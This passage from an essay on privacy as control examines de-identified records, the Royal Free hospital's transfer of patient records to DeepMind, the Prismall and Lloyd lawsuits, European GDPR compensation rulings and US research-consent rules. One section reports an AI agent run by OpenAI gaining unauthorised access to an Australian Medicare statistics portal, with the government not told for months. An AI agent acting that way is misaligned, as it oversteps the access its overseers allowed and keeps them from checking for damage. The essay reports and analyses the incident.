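These examples suggest that a de-identified record can still be information about a person, in the sense that it describes her, even when no one can learn anything about her from it. Froomkin's words cover both senses, but most of the reasons for valuing control, such as avoiding embarrassment and choosing what to reveal to whom, apply only while someone could connect the record to her. The woman who objects to contraception has a different complaint, that she was made to contribute to something she opposes. Her complaint may be a good one, but a taxpayer could make the same complaint about a war, and nobody would call that a loss of privacy.

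Dinerstein's position was stronger than hers because his record still had dates and notes in it when it went to a company that might have known where he was on those dates, and because he had a specific promise about sales. If the hospital had sent Google only totals, such as the number of patients who came back within a month, it would be much harder to say that it had released anything about him.

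### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an AI agent run by OpenAI gained unauthorised access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Officials said it had reached no personal records. The magazine Information Age reported in November that the government had not learned of the incident until September. The prime minister said the incident's direct effects were minor but called it "completely unacceptable".

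If the officials were right, it is difficult to find a patient whom anyone wronged. The statistics came from patients' claims, but so do the figures in any published public health report, and nobody needs a patient's permission to read those. The exception would be if some figures described groups so small that individuals could be identified, as in Froomkin's census example. A right against risk would also give patients a complaint if the agent had come substantially close to their records, but access to statistics does not by itself show that it did.

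The agency in charge of the portal has a better claim, because it had the authority to decide who could get in and the agent got in without its permission, much as the stranger got into Ripstein's house. OpenAI chose to run the agent and is answerable for what it did, though it would be odd to say that the software itself breached a duty. The months of silence are arguably a separate wrong to the Australian government, which could not check for damage it did not know about.

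Everyone with legal authority over the Chicago records had agreed to the transfer, and each record described one person's illnesses. In Australia, nobody with authority had agreed to the access, but the data described no one in particular. An Australian patient who sued would be in much the same position as a plaintiff Kavanaugh imagined in *TransUnion*, a Hawaii resident who sues a factory for polluting someone else's land in Maine.

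## Identifiable records given to DeepMind by a London hospital

The Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust runs hospitals in Hampstead, Barnet and Enfield. From October 2015 it gave the identifiable records of about 1.6 million people to DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google. Unlike the records the University of Chicago sent to Google, these included patients' names. They were for Streams, a phone app that warns doctors when a patient may have acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can be fatal.

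Nobody told the patients, asked their permission or gave them a chance to opt out. The records included names, so nobody could argue, as they could in the Chicago case, that the data was no longer about identifiable people. The hospital's defence was that it had shared the records for patients' care.

### What the hospital sent

The fullest account is in *Prismall v Google UK* (2023), a High Court ruling in a lawsuit one of the patients brought. Much of that account comes from Cían Hughes, a doctor who was central to developing Streams, and his evidence never went to trial. In 2015, the hospital was already sending data to University College London for an earlier kidney project. When that project ended, the hospital thought it more efficient to redirect the feed to DeepMind than to build a new one. It also sent up to four years of older records in one go.

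The records were mostly short electronic messages that the hospital's computers generated when a patient arrived, left or had a test. A message could include the patient's name, address, date of birth and ethnic origin, along with a test result and sometimes a clinician's notes. The hospital also sent codes for past diagnoses and procedures. DeepMind stored all this in a secure data centre that only a few of its staff could access.

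DeepMind first tested Streams on invented patients. Then, at intervals between December 2015 and December 2016, the hospital's clinicians compared Streams' results with those of their usual methods. Hughes estimated that the clinicians used the records of 200 to 300 real patients, all under the care of the kidney team. If he is right, DeepMind held the records of more than 5,000 other patients for each one whose record the clinicians used.

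Streams, which used no AI, went live in February 2017. It applied a standard NHS rule to changes in a patient's creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. It sent alerts to clinicians, who could then open the patient's records on the same phone.

The September 2015 agreement, due to end on 29 September 2017, was much broader than this. It also covered tools for detecting and diagnosing illness across "a range of diagnoses and organ systems". In January 2016 the two organisations signed a memorandum that described the hospital as a development site for DeepMind's future projects. Google maintained that these wider plans were never carried out and that DeepMind had used the data only for Streams.

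### The regulator's finding and the hospital's defence

The campaign group medConfidential complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, in June 2016. A year later the ICO found that the hospital had broken the Data Protection Act. The Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, said in the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) that patients would not "have reasonably expected" this use of their information. She could have fined the hospital up to £500,000, but instead asked it to sign an undertaking to find a proper legal basis for such projects and to commission an audit.

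The finding was against the hospital because, legally, DeepMind was only processing the data on the hospital's instructions. DeepMind still admitted that it had "underestimated the complexity of the NHS".

Royal Free London defended itself in reply to Dame Fiona Caldicott, an official who advised the NHS on confidentiality and had raised the same objection in February 2017. The hospital said that it had used real data to check that the app showed patients' information accurately, as the NHS routinely does with new systems, and that no responsible hospital would use an untested system. It also said that it had controlled the data throughout, and that nobody had used the data for AI research or shared it with Google's products. It added that up to 40,000 people a year die preventably in British hospitals from conditions like acute kidney injury because staff miss the warning signs.

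The legal argument relied on implied consent. A doctor does not ask a patient's permission before showing her blood results to a colleague, because a patient who seeks treatment can be taken to agree to such sharing. Implied consent covers "direct care", meaning activities that contribute directly to treating that patient. The hospital said that testing Streams was direct care, and Linklaters, the law firm that carried out the audit, agreed in 2018. Linklaters drew on the *Source Informatics* ruling about anonymous prescription data to argue that a hospital breaches confidence only if the disclosure would trouble the conscience of a reasonable health professional.

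Caldicott, then the National Data Guardian (2018), replied in a letter to Denham that the test should be what the patient would reasonably expect. She also rejected Linklaters' view that there is no breach unless the patient suffers some detriment, and said that interfering with a patient's reasonable expectation of privacy was enough. This is very close to saying that a hospital can wrong a patient without harming her.

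### Contextual integrity

Caldicott's test resembles contextual integrity, the theory from which Menges took his metaphor of flow. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed it in the 2000s, most fully in her book *Privacy in Context* (2010). She thought that people have a right to the appropriate flow of information about them, which is different from a right to secrecy or control. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on the norms of the setting, such as a hospital, a bank or a friendship.

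To apply the theory, we first describe the flow of information, including whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. The terms might require the recipient to keep it confidential or use it only for a certain purpose. A pharmacist acts appropriately if he warns a patient's doctor about a dangerous combination of drugs, but he violates the patient's privacy if he tells the patient's landlord about the same drugs.

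Next we compare the flow with the norms of the setting. If it departs from them, there is a presumption against it. Someone can rebut this presumption by showing that the new flow serves people's interests and the purposes of the setting better than the old one. Nissenbaum needed this step because otherwise her theory would forbid every improvement that people were not yet used to.

The norms for medical records in England were fairly explicit in 2015. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, had issued guidance that they should generally get consent before disclosing identifiable information for purposes other than the patient's care or local clinical audit. Under the NHS code of practice, staff were to use no more identifiable information than they needed, and to limit access to people who needed to know.

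Suppose the hospital admits a man with pneumonia in March 2017. His creatinine rises overnight, Streams sends an alert, and a kidney nurse comes to treat him. The information is about him, the hospital sends it, and his clinicians receive it to care for him. The only new element is that DeepMind handles the data on the way. An outside company, Carelink, was already running the earlier feed, so a contractor that follows the hospital's instructions does not seem much of a departure, and the flow is appropriate.

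The 200 to 300 kidney patients in the tests were in a similar position, since their own clinicians looked at the same records on a second screen. Caldicott thought testing could not be direct care, because nobody could yet rely on the app. In the High Court, Mrs Justice Heather Williams thought this limited comparison clearly was direct care. For these patients, her view seems closer to Nissenbaum's theory, because the recipients and the information were the same as before.

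Suppose a woman went to the hospital once, in 2014, with a broken wrist and then moved to Cornwall. In October 2015, the hospital sends her X-ray report to DeepMind, a company she has never dealt with, on terms that allow it to develop tools unrelated to her wrist. Both the recipient and the terms depart from the norms, so there is a presumption against this flow.

The hospital could answer that it cannot know in advance whose kidneys will fail. Streams had to monitor every patient who had a relevant blood test, and older results could show what was normal for that patient. This is a good argument for including patients who were in the hospital once the app was running, even if they never developed a kidney problem, but a poor one for including the woman in Cornwall. It cannot apply to patients who had died before October 2015, whose records the hospital also sent. In 2016 or 2017 the hospital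 asked DeepMind to delete everything from before about November 2014, which suggests it could manage without much of what it had sent.

To rebut the presumption, the hospital would have to show that this particular flow was necessary for medicine, not just that kidney injury is dangerous. When the records arrived, DeepMind was still building the app, using invented patients. The hospital could have put up notices and let people opt out. It could also have applied for permission under section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006, which allows hospitals to share confidential information without consent in some circumstances. In *Prismall v Google* (2024), the Court of Appeal noted that it had not done so. The presumption stands in the case of the woman with the broken wrist.

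### Where this differs from control

The control account gives the same answer for her, because the hospital released information about her without giving her a say. The two theories give different answers for the man with pneumonia. Nobody asked him about DeepMind either, so on Froomkin's definition, taken literally, he lost as much control as she did.

A control theorist can say that the patient agreed to the flow of his records by seeking treatment. But he had probably never heard of DeepMind, so we can only work out what he agreed to by asking what patients normally expect to happen to their records. Those expectations are part of what Nissenbaum means by norms, so the control account gives a sensible answer here only by relying on her theory.

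The control account does better if the man distrusts Google and would have refused to let it handle his records, even at some risk to his kidneys. On that account his refusal matters because the information is about him, whereas on Nissenbaum's theory it matters only if the norms of medicine give it weight. NHS guidance did give it weight, since a clinician could rely on implied consent only as long as the patient did not object, but the man could not object because nobody had told him.

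The two accounts also differ when patients do have control over their records. Suppose a hospital offers patients a £20 voucher to let a life insurer read their records. A patient who understands and accepts the offer has exercised control, so on the control account she has no complaint about privacy. Nissenbaum could still object, because if such deals became common, patients might stop telling doctors about their drinking.

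Her theory is hard to apply when people in the same setting disagree about its norms. The Royal Free said hospitals routinely test new systems on real data, so many clinicians presumably thought this was normal. Caldicott thought patients would not expect it. Denham (2018) wrote that she knew of no guidance that specifically addressed how health organisations could avoid breaching confidence when introducing technology like Streams. Caldicott has the better argument, because patients are the ones who confide, and confidentiality is meant to let them do so safely. But this argument depends on the norm's purpose, so someone who only described what people in hospitals usually do could not use it.

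Breaking a norm also does not always wrong a particular person. A surgeon who swears while his patient is under anaesthetic breaks a norm of the operating theatre, but it would be odd to say that he wrongs the patient. Doctors owe confidentiality to each patient, however. If the hospital wronged the woman with the broken wrist, it did so by breaking a norm that existed to protect her, not simply by making an unusual transfer.

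### Did the transfer serve patients' care?

The judge saw some merit in Google's argument that the transfer was itself direct care. Streams could not work without patients' data, so she would have counted the transfer as direct care if the hospital had sent the data shortly before the app needed it. But the hospital sent the data about 16 months before the app went live. She assumed in the patients' favour that DeepMind had stored it for up to 12 months longer than care required.

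On this view, the hospital's main fault was its timing. Caldicott also doubted that it was proportionate to use so many people's records for an app that would benefit relatively few of them. She accepted that Streams was valuable, and compared it to searching a whole population's records for the few people at high risk. That comparison seems fair, and it explains why the defence is much stronger for some patients than for others.

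The law firm A&O Shearman called DeepMind's involvement in many ways a "red herring", because most of the regulator's criticisms would still have applied if the hospital had built the app itself. This is a fair point about the Data Protection Act, but on Nissenbaum's theory it matters who receives the information, and DeepMind had commercial plans that the hospital did not. The woman with the broken wrist might not mind the hospital testing new software on her old X-ray report, but still object to Google having a copy.

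Hughes said that Streams had produced an estimated 52,000 alerts. The estimate does not measure how many patients recovered because of the app. The hospital stopped using Streams to detect kidney injury around November 2019 and had stopped using it altogether by the end of January 2023.

Some patients had benefited from an alert, but the judge did not count this against the claim. She thought that someone who already had a claim when DeepMind received his data would not lose it just because the app later helped him, although the help might reduce his damages.

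### Suing for everyone at once

If each patient's claim were worth £100, nobody would hire a lawyer to recover it, but 1.6 million such claims would be worth £160 million. English law has no general class action outside competition and consumer cases. Under a group litigation order, each claimant has to sign up, which makes small claims uneconomic. In a representative action, one person sues on behalf of everyone with "the same interest", and the others need not know about it.

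Richard Lloyd tried this on behalf of more than four million iPhone users whose activity Google had allegedly tracked without their consent. He sought the same sum for each of them as compensation for loss of control over their data. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court stopped the claim. It held that the Data Protection Act 1998 gave compensation only for material damage, such as financial loss, or for distress, so each person would have to prove what they had suffered. It added that even if loss of control had counted, the loss would have been trivial for some of the class, who had visited a single relevant website once and seen no targeted advertising as a result.

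But the Supreme Court accepted that damages for loss of control were available for a different wrong, the misuse of private information. English courts had already awarded them in a case against the publisher of the *Daily Mirror*. So, unlike the American court that turned Dinerstein away, an English court can compensate someone for losing control of private information even if she suffers no distress. Brick Court Chambers' *Scope for representative proceedings for misuse of private information* (2023) described this as an apparent opening for victims of data breaches to sue as a class.

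Andrew Prismall, who had received extensive treatment at the Royal Free, tried to use it. He dropped an earlier data protection claim after *Lloyd* and sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information on behalf of all 1.6 million patients. To show that the patients had the same interest, his lawyers had to leave out everything that made one patient's case stronger than another's. They accepted that the claim would fail unless every member of the class had a realistic prospect of winning. The court therefore had to consider a hypothetical claimant with the weakest possible case, whom the lawyers called the "lowest common denominator".

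Williams imagined a patient who went to the hospital once, for nothing embarrassing, gave the receptionist his name and part of his address, and left without seeing a clinician. He then posted about the visit on social media. DeepMind stored his record securely for up to a year, nobody opened it, and he was not upset. In May 2023 she held that he had no realistic prospect of showing a reasonable expectation of privacy, or of winning more than nominal damages, so she struck out the claim for everyone. Linklaters had found an average of more than 100 messages per patient, but the claim had to work even for the patient with the weakest case.

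The Court of Appeal dismissed Prismall's appeal in December 2024. It agreed that patients normally, but not always, have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their medical notes. It gave the example of a man who tells the world that he went to hospital with a suspected broken leg, which turned out to be bruised, and got a painkiller. If his record contains nothing more, he cannot sue over it. To exclude such people from the class, someone would have had to find out what each patient had published.

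Google supported this argument with a newspaper article in which Prismall talked about his liver transplant to encourage football fans to become organ donors. The judges called this use of his altruism "not an attractive" argument.

On Nissenbaum's theory, the man with the bruised leg has a better complaint than the court allowed. He told his friends about his leg, but that is a different flow of information from the hospital telling a technology company, and it did not change what the hospital owed him. The control account gives a similar answer, since he chose to tell his friends and not the company. The judges replied that a doctor's professional duties are separate from this kind of lawsuit, which requires a certain level of seriousness.

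The hospital passed on the records of all 1.6 million patients without asking them. To bring a single claim, the lawyers relied on this shared fact and set aside the sensitive diagnoses, the long histories and any distress, which left almost a pure case of harmless wronging. The courts judged how serious it was largely by what the record contained and who had seen it, and gave little weight to the failure to ask. The judge also held that the size of the class did not strengthen any one person's claim.

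A court could instead have ruled first on whether Google had acted unlawfully, and left patients to prove their own losses afterwards. Lord Leggatt had suggested this in *Lloyd*, but it would have cost too much in both cases. The Court of Appeal also asked whether Prismall wanted to continue on behalf of only the patients whose X-ray records or blood tests the hospital had sent, since the judge's reasons did not appear to cover them. His barrister did not take up the suggestion. Google's barrister said this was because such a small class would not be worth the expense.

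The law firm HSF Kramer (2023) thought that a representative claim might still succeed if the information was so sensitive, and the intrusion so extreme, that even the weakest claimant had a good case. The patients of a single HIV clinic might qualify. Panopticon's *Prismall in the Court of Appeal* (2024), from the barristers' chambers that had represented Prismall, was more pessimistic. It argued that even if 99.9% of people would keep a piece of information private, the few who publish it are enough to defeat the claim for everyone.

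### What the ruling left undecided

The Court of Appeal said it was not deciding whether any patients had valid claims, and both sides accepted that some individuals might win. Prismall's lawyers had relied on the regulator's 2017 letter to argue that DeepMind used all 1.6 million records in the tests, and the court did not settle whether they or Hughes were right. It also did not need to decide how far direct care extends, so the disagreement between Caldicott and the High Court judge remains.

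The decision also doesn't show that the hospital owed nothing to the man who left the waiting room. A threshold of seriousness excludes small wrongs as well as baseless complaints, so a court can reject a claim as too minor without deciding that the defendant was entitled to act as it did.

A patient whose records described years of psychiatric treatment would have a much stronger case than his. But she would have to find out that her records were among those the hospital had sent, pay for her own lawyer, and show that she was not too late to sue over something that began in 2015.

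## Data leaked but not misused: European and British rulings

*Lloyd* concerned the Data Protection Act 1998, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, anyone who suffers "material or non-material damage" from an infringement of the regulation can claim compensation. If a patient's record leaked but nobody defrauded or exposed the patient, they would usually have to show non-material damage.

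A claimant therefore has to prove both a wrong (the infringement) and a harm (the damage). Someone who was wronged but not harmed gets no compensation, unless losing control of one's data is itself damage. Recital 85 in the preamble gives some support for that view, since it lists "loss of control over their personal data" among the kinds of damage that a breach can cause, alongside identity theft and financial loss.

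### Infringement alone is not enough

In 2017 the Austrian postal company Österreichische Post began using an algorithm to estimate people's political sympathies from social and demographic data. One man was offended that the algorithm had linked him with a particular party, though the company had told nobody else. He claimed compensation for upset, loss of confidence and a feeling of exposure. He lost in the lower courts because Austrian law required more serious damage.

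Austria's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for all member states, what Article 82 requires. The Advocate General, who advises the judges, thought that compensation should not cover "mere upset". The judges held that an infringement alone gives nobody a right to compensation, but that national courts may not require the damage to reach a certain level of seriousness (summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-300/21*, 2023).

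The ruling corrected some German courts. The law firm activeMind.legal cites a Düsseldorf labour court that held in 2020 that a person suffers damage as soon as someone prevents her from controlling her data. But the Court of Justice said little about what does count as damage, and a comment in EU Law Live said the judges could have been much clearer.

### Fear of misuse, and control lost for a while

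In 2019 hackers broke into the systems of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency, and personal data on about six million people appeared on the internet. One of them said she feared that someone would misuse her data, or even blackmail or kidnap her. In its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-340/21* (2023), the Court of Justice held that such a fear can be damage in itself, but that the national court must check that the fear is well founded in the person's circumstances.

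In January 2024 the Court ruled on a case in which the risk of misuse was very small. Staff at a German electronics shop had given a man's new appliance to a customer who jumped the queue, along with papers showing the man's address, employer, income and bank details. The man got the papers back within half an hour, and the other customer had not noticed them. The Court held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse does not entitle a person to compensation.

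A person can lose control of her data without being afraid, or even knowing. In *Agentsia po vpisvaniyata v OL* (2024), a Bulgarian agency published a company's founding document in the online commercial register, including personal details of OL that the law did not require it to publish and that OL had not agreed to release. The Court held that losing control for a limited time can be enough for non-material damage, and that the person need not show further tangible consequences. She must still prove that she actually suffered damage, however minimal.

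The court has been ambiguous about whether losing control of data is itself damage or only a cause of it. In the passages that the law firm DAC Beachcroft quotes from two earlier rulings, the judges wrote of a short loss of control "causing" non-material damage, or said that it may "cause" such damage. Since nothing causes itself, this wording suggests that the damage is something further, such as distress. But in the case of the hacked revenue agency, the same court had said that EU legislators meant "damage" to include the mere loss of control.

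In 2025 the Court ruled again on whether feelings can count as damage. An employee of Quirin Privatbank, a German bank, had mistakenly sent confidential information about a job applicant to someone else in the industry. According to heise online's *Job application data breach*, the applicant worried that it would reach his past or future employers, and felt humiliated that an outsider knew about his failed salary negotiations. The Court held that such feelings can be damage if he proves that he had them "with their negative consequences". In *Latest CJEU ruling in the Quirin case*, the law firm Freshfields expected this phrase to narrow claims considerably, but still called it controversial whether loss of control is damage in itself.

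### A hundred euros for a telephone number

Germany's highest civil court had already answered that question. Between January 2018 and September 2019, unknown people entered random digits into a Facebook tool that let users find others by telephone number. When a number matched an account, they copied the account's details and so learned whose number it was. In April 2021 the data they collected on about 533 million users appeared online. One German user had made his number visible only to himself but had left a separate setting, which controlled who could find him by that number, on its default of "everyone".

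A court in Bonn awarded the claimant €250, but an appeal court in Cologne reversed the award. The Cologne judges thought he had not shown that he controlled his telephone number beforehand, since telephone numbers exist for other people to call. They also held that a loss of control is not damage unless it has further consequences.

In *VI ZR 10/24* (2024), the Bundesgerichtshof rejected both points and held that even a brief loss of control can be non-material damage, without any misuse or other noticeable consequence. The claimant has to prove the loss, but once he does, it counts as damage in itself, and any fear only adds to it. To show that he had control beforehand, he only had to say that he gave his number out deliberately and selectively. He would also have had control under Westin's definition, since people who share their number with friends are still deciding who gets it.

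The judges sent the case back to Cologne with advice about how much to award. They doubted that less than €10 would be adequate, and had no objection to about €100 for the loss of control alone. A court should consider how sensitive the data are, how many people could get them, how long the loss lasted, and whether the person can regain control. If he can, the court could use the effort that would take, in this case changing his number, as a guide. He could get more if he proved that the leak had affected him psychologically.

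The Court of Justice has ruled that damages under Article 82 of the GDPR may only compensate, not punish or deter, so the amount does not depend on how serious the infringement was or whether it was deliberate.

### Pension statements sent to old addresses

In August 2019 Equiniti, which ran the pension scheme for Sussex Police, posted more than 750 annual statements to officers' old addresses. Each statement was headed "Private and Confidential" and gave the officer's date of birth, national insurance number, salary and police service. About 100 came back unopened and officers recovered some 60 themselves, but nobody knows what happened to most of the rest.

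More than 400 officers sued, most of them over their fear of what a stranger might do with the information. In February 2024 the High Court allowed 14 claims to continue, because only those claimants had evidence that anyone had opened their envelope. Mr Justice Nicklin called the others a "near miss", and compared them to a lorry almost hitting a pedestrian and to a defamatory letter that never arrives. Kavanaugh used very similar comparisons in *TransUnion*.

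In *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), Lord Justice Warby of the Court of Appeal disagreed about what counts as an infringement. The GDPR regulates the "processing" of personal data, which includes recording, storing, using and disclosing them. Equiniti had admitted that it processed the officers' data when it stored the wrong addresses and printed and posted the statements. The officers could therefore argue that it infringed their rights even if nobody read the statements. The GDPR's definition of processing is broader than Froomkin's definition, which covers only the acquisition and release of information.

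English courts no longer have to follow new rulings from the Court of Justice, but Warby saw no good reason to depart from them. He therefore held that data protection law has no threshold of seriousness. He did require a fear to be objectively well founded, judged by what the officer knew or should have known at the time, since it can be reasonable to fear something that never happens.

Each officer must show specific reasons to expect that someone would open the envelope and misuse what was inside. Most people who get a stranger's private letter return it, keep it or throw it away, and few former homes of police officers have criminals living in them. Warby thought it relevant that only 37 of those affected had accepted free fraud protection, and that nobody had found misuse in nearly six years. One officer might have a better case than most, because his old home belonged to the parents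 of a former partner with whom he had quarrelled over money. The Court of Appeal sent the claims back for a judge to check one by one.

The officers had at first also claimed for loss of control. They dropped that claim after *Lloyd*, although the judges in *Lloyd* had expressly left the GDPR out of their analysis. The Court of Appeal therefore did not have to decide whether an English court should follow the Bundesgerichtshof.

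### If the data were medical

A telephone number is much less private than a diagnosis. The German judges said that the sensitivity of the data should affect the amount of compensation, and referred to the GDPR's list of specially protected data, which includes health data. Recital 85 also lists "loss of confidentiality of personal data protected by professional secrecy" as a kind of damage, which covers most of what patients tell their doctors. A patient should therefore be able to get more than €100, other things being equal.

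But courts can't use the cost of regaining control to decide how much more to award for leaked health data. A man can change his telephone number, but a woman whose abortion becomes known cannot make it private again. A court would have to estimate the value of control that nobody can restore, as courts already estimate damages for scars.

If leaving 100,000 files on a server without a password breached the GDPR's security rules, the hospital probably infringed the rights of all the patients, just as Equiniti arguably infringed the rights of officers whose envelopes stayed closed. The 500 patients whose files the intruder read clearly lost control of their data. The 19,500 whose files he only copied also seem to have lost control while he had the laptop, though the Facebook ruling concerned a much greater exposure, since anyone could find that data online.

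The 80,000 people are the hardest group to classify. Their files were briefly available to anyone who found the server, which is a little like the Bulgarian register. But the register was easy to find, and nobody opened these files, as in the electronics shop case. A national court could reasonably rule either way.

Some of the 80,000 might succeed by claiming for fear instead. Suppose the hospital tells a patient by letter on Monday that an intruder may have her psychiatric notes, and writes again on Friday to say the logs show he never opened them. On Warby's test, her fear was probably well founded for those four days because, unlike a householder with someone else's post, the intruder was looking through private files. Her neighbour, also a patient, was sent the same letters but was on holiday and opened both on Saturday. The neighbour was never afraid and so gets nothing. If the two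 have equal claims against the hospital, those claims cannot rest on fear.

The Bundesgerichtshof's approach treats the two women alike. It could also apply to a patient who never hears of the leak, although in practice she would not sue. It may not help the woman with depression, because her record never left the hospital.

### Paying for the wrong, or recognising more harm?

Arguably, the German judges now award compensation for harmless wrongs and call those wrongs damage. The loss that the Facebook user has to prove is hard to distinguish from the wrong itself, as is Citron and Solove's "control harm". The UK Supreme Court made a similar objection in *Lloyd*, holding that the claimants' alleged loss of control was the same thing as the breach.

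But an infringement does not always involve a loss of control. Österreichische Post may have broken the law by guessing a man's politics, but his data stayed where they were. A hospital that takes too long to answer a patient's request for her own record infringes her rights without letting anyone else see it. Patients can also lose control when the hospital has done nothing wrong, as when hackers defeat adequate security.

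The rules for setting the amount of compensation also suggest that the judges are measuring a loss. Under Article 82, the amount depends on how many people could have read the file and how long it was exposed, but not on whether a clerk leaked it out of spite or by accident. The clerk's motive would matter if the judges were compensating for the wrong itself. *Compensation for non-material damage in EU enactments* (Magnus, 2025) lists other non-financial losses that EU law compensates, including lost holiday time, which leaves a traveller worse off even if the tour operator refunds her.

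Losing control can be a loss in the same ordinary sense. In treating it as one, the courts have mostly recognised an existing kind of harm. If a stranger has copied your house key, you are worse off even if he never comes, because you now have to buy a new lock or live with the risk. The German judges' suggestion about the cost of changing a telephone number follows the same reasoning.

This explanation does not cover every case. Suppose your key goes missing for an hour, and a camera shows that nobody touched it. You do not need a new lock, and it is hard to say how you are worse off. The Bundesgerichtshof held that even a brief loss of control over data can be enough for compensation. But if a court paid someone whose data were briefly exposed, when nobody had looked her up and she had not worried, it would be paying her for the time she lost control, which looks like compensation for a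 harmless wrong.

European law can respond to harmless wrongs more openly through remedies other than compensation. The Facebook user also asked for an order to stop the company from using his number for anything beyond securing his login. The Cologne court refused to consider this because he could delete the number himself. The Bundesgerichtshof held that he was entitled to have a court consider it, since he would lose the extra login security if he deleted the number. To get the order, he would have to show that the company was processing his number unlawfully, but not that he was worse off. Regulators can also fine a company that has harmed nobody, and the Advocate General relied on the existence of other remedies when he argued against compensating people for mere upset.

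### The worry about mass claims

If every person in the Facebook leak received €100, the company would owe about €53 billion. Many of them live outside the GDPR's reach and most will never sue, but the total shows why businesses care about such small awards. Slaughter and May's *Data claims must be proved* says that *Lloyd* curbed mass claims in Britain and that claimants have since looked for new ways to bring them. Harris-Davison (2026) reported in October, in *Businesses could face flood of 'trivial' compensation claims over GDPR worries*, that a win for the police officers could bring a "raft" of such claims.

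The officers' case gives some support to this worry. Their lawyers produced 2,696 pages of individual statements, in which more than 80 officers used the same phrase, "baffled and frustrated". The officers sought £1,250 each, while the legal costs were very large. Equiniti's barrister said it was not credible that police officers, who are used to danger, were distressed about a pension forecast.

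Warby did not accept that this made the claims abusive. He quoted an earlier judge's remark that refusing to hear a claim for a £50 debt would be "an affront to justice", and thought the county court's small claims procedure would suit cases like these. He expected many awards to be modest. He also left room for courts to hold that passing irritation is not damage. Such a rule would exclude many of the claims that a seriousness threshold would, though the Advocate General had conceded that the line between upset and damage is fine.

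Requiring fear makes mass claims harder to bring, because each person has to prove her own state of mind. But it gives people a reason to exaggerate their fear and penalises those who stay calm. Thirty-four officers indicated that they had not been distressed. A fixed sum for loss of control would give them the same award as their more anxious colleagues and be much cheaper to administer, but it would make very large claims easier to bring.

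Campaigners worry about the opposite danger. In *Legal Analysis*, Schrems's examination of the Advocate General's opinion in the Austrian case, the campaign group noyb warned that the Court of Justice might "severely limit enforcement" of privacy rights. That is a good reason to let people sue together when their claims are too small to bring alone, but not to count every infringement as damage, because Article 82 is not meant to deter.

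Equiniti appealed, and the UK Supreme Court's *Michael Farley and 431 others v Paymaster (1836) Limited* lists a hearing on 7 and 8 October 2026 but no judgment yet. According to Law360's *Equiniti Says Police Data Claims Too Trivial To Merit Damages*, the company urged the justices to rule that trivial breaches cannot lead to compensation. The justices have to decide whether there is a threshold of seriousness. The officers abandoned their claim for loss of control before the case reached the Court of Appeal, so a win for them would not settle whether loss of control counts as damage in English law.

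## The US research-consent rule and Froomkin's objection to it

The Royal Free said in its defense that it had sent DeepMind the records for patients' care. Researchers who want records for another purpose need a different justification, and in the United States the standard one is informed consent under a federal regulation known as the Common Rule. A revised version of the rule took effect in January 2019. Froomkin, who had defined informational privacy as control almost twenty years earlier, argued that the revision kept the word "consent" but abandoned most of its meaning.

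### When researchers have to ask

The Common Rule dates from 1991 and covers federally supported research on people. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), it rests partly on the Belmont Report, a 1970s statement of research ethics that stressed respect for people's autonomy. An institutional review board, the American name for a research ethics committee, must approve each project. Researchers normally have to get each participant's agreement after explaining the study's purpose, procedures and risks.

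The rule has large exceptions. It covers stored records and samples only if the researcher can "readily" work out whose they are. Once someone removes the name and address from a blood sample or a genome sequence, it no longer counts as identifiable, and researchers can use it without consent. The University of Pittsburgh's *Exempt Criteria 45 CFR 46.104(d)(4)* describes another exemption, which lets researchers use identifiable records without consent if they record nothing that would identify the patients and do not contact them. A researcher could read a woman's psychiatric notes with her name at the top, provided he left the name out of his spreadsheet. On the access account she has lost privacy, whatever the spreadsheet contains. If the notes come from a hospital, HIPAA may still require her authorisation or a board's waiver.

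A board can also waive consent for identifiable records. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) requires that the research involve no more than minimal risk and be impracticable without the waiver, and that the waiver not "adversely affect the rights and welfare" of the patients. Anyone who thinks patients have a right to decide who uses their records must conclude that every waiver adversely affects that right, so no board could grant one. Boards do grant waivers, so they presumably read "rights" more narrowly.

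*Waving Goodbye to Waivers of Consent* describes research without consent as remarkably successful over twenty-five years, "if success is measured by a lack of adverse events". The lack of adverse events is good evidence that such research rarely harms people, but it is no evidence of whether researchers wrong them, since a harmless wrong would not produce an adverse event.

### What changed in 2019

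According to *Implementing Regulatory Broad Consent Under the Revised Common Rule* (2021), the regulators first proposed to require consent for later research on all biospecimens (stored blood, tissue and similar material), identifiable or not. They dropped this after public comments, so researchers can still use de-identified samples without consent. But researchers who collect identifiable information or samples for a study must now tell people either that they might remove the identifiers and reuse the material without asking again, or that they will never do so.

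The new option was broad consent, which lets a donor agree once to the storage of her material and its use in unplanned future research. Before 2019, a team that wanted identifiable samples for a study the original form had not described had to go back to the donors for consent, get a waiver, or strip the identifiers. The broad consent form must describe in general terms what types of research and institutions might be involved, and state how long the permission lasts, which can be forever. Unless the donor will be told about particular studies, the form must also warn her that she might have refused some of them. For each new study, a board carries out a limited review, mainly to check that the study fits the consent and that the researchers will protect her privacy.

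The revision was therefore a smaller change than it might seem. Researchers could already avoid asking for consent by removing names, and a donor who gives broad consent is at least told something. Froomkin objects that what the donor is told cannot make that consent informed.

### Froomkin's argument

Froomkin made the case in *Big Data: Destroyer of Informed Consent* (2018), a post on the legal blog Balkinization, and developed it in a law-journal article with the same title. He wrote in *Just Uploaded–Big Data* (2019) that when he presented an earlier version at Yale, some medical professionals responded with "the polite form of howls of rage".

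Froomkin argued that informed consent requires at least that the person asking know what she is asking for, and ideally that the person agreeing understand it too. Much of the appeal of big data analysis is that it can find patterns nobody predicted in very large collections of data. So when a researcher asks a patient for her record for this purpose, neither of them can know what it will help to discover or how likely it is that someone will later re-identify it. He concluded that informed consent, as people used to understand it, is impossible for this kind of research.

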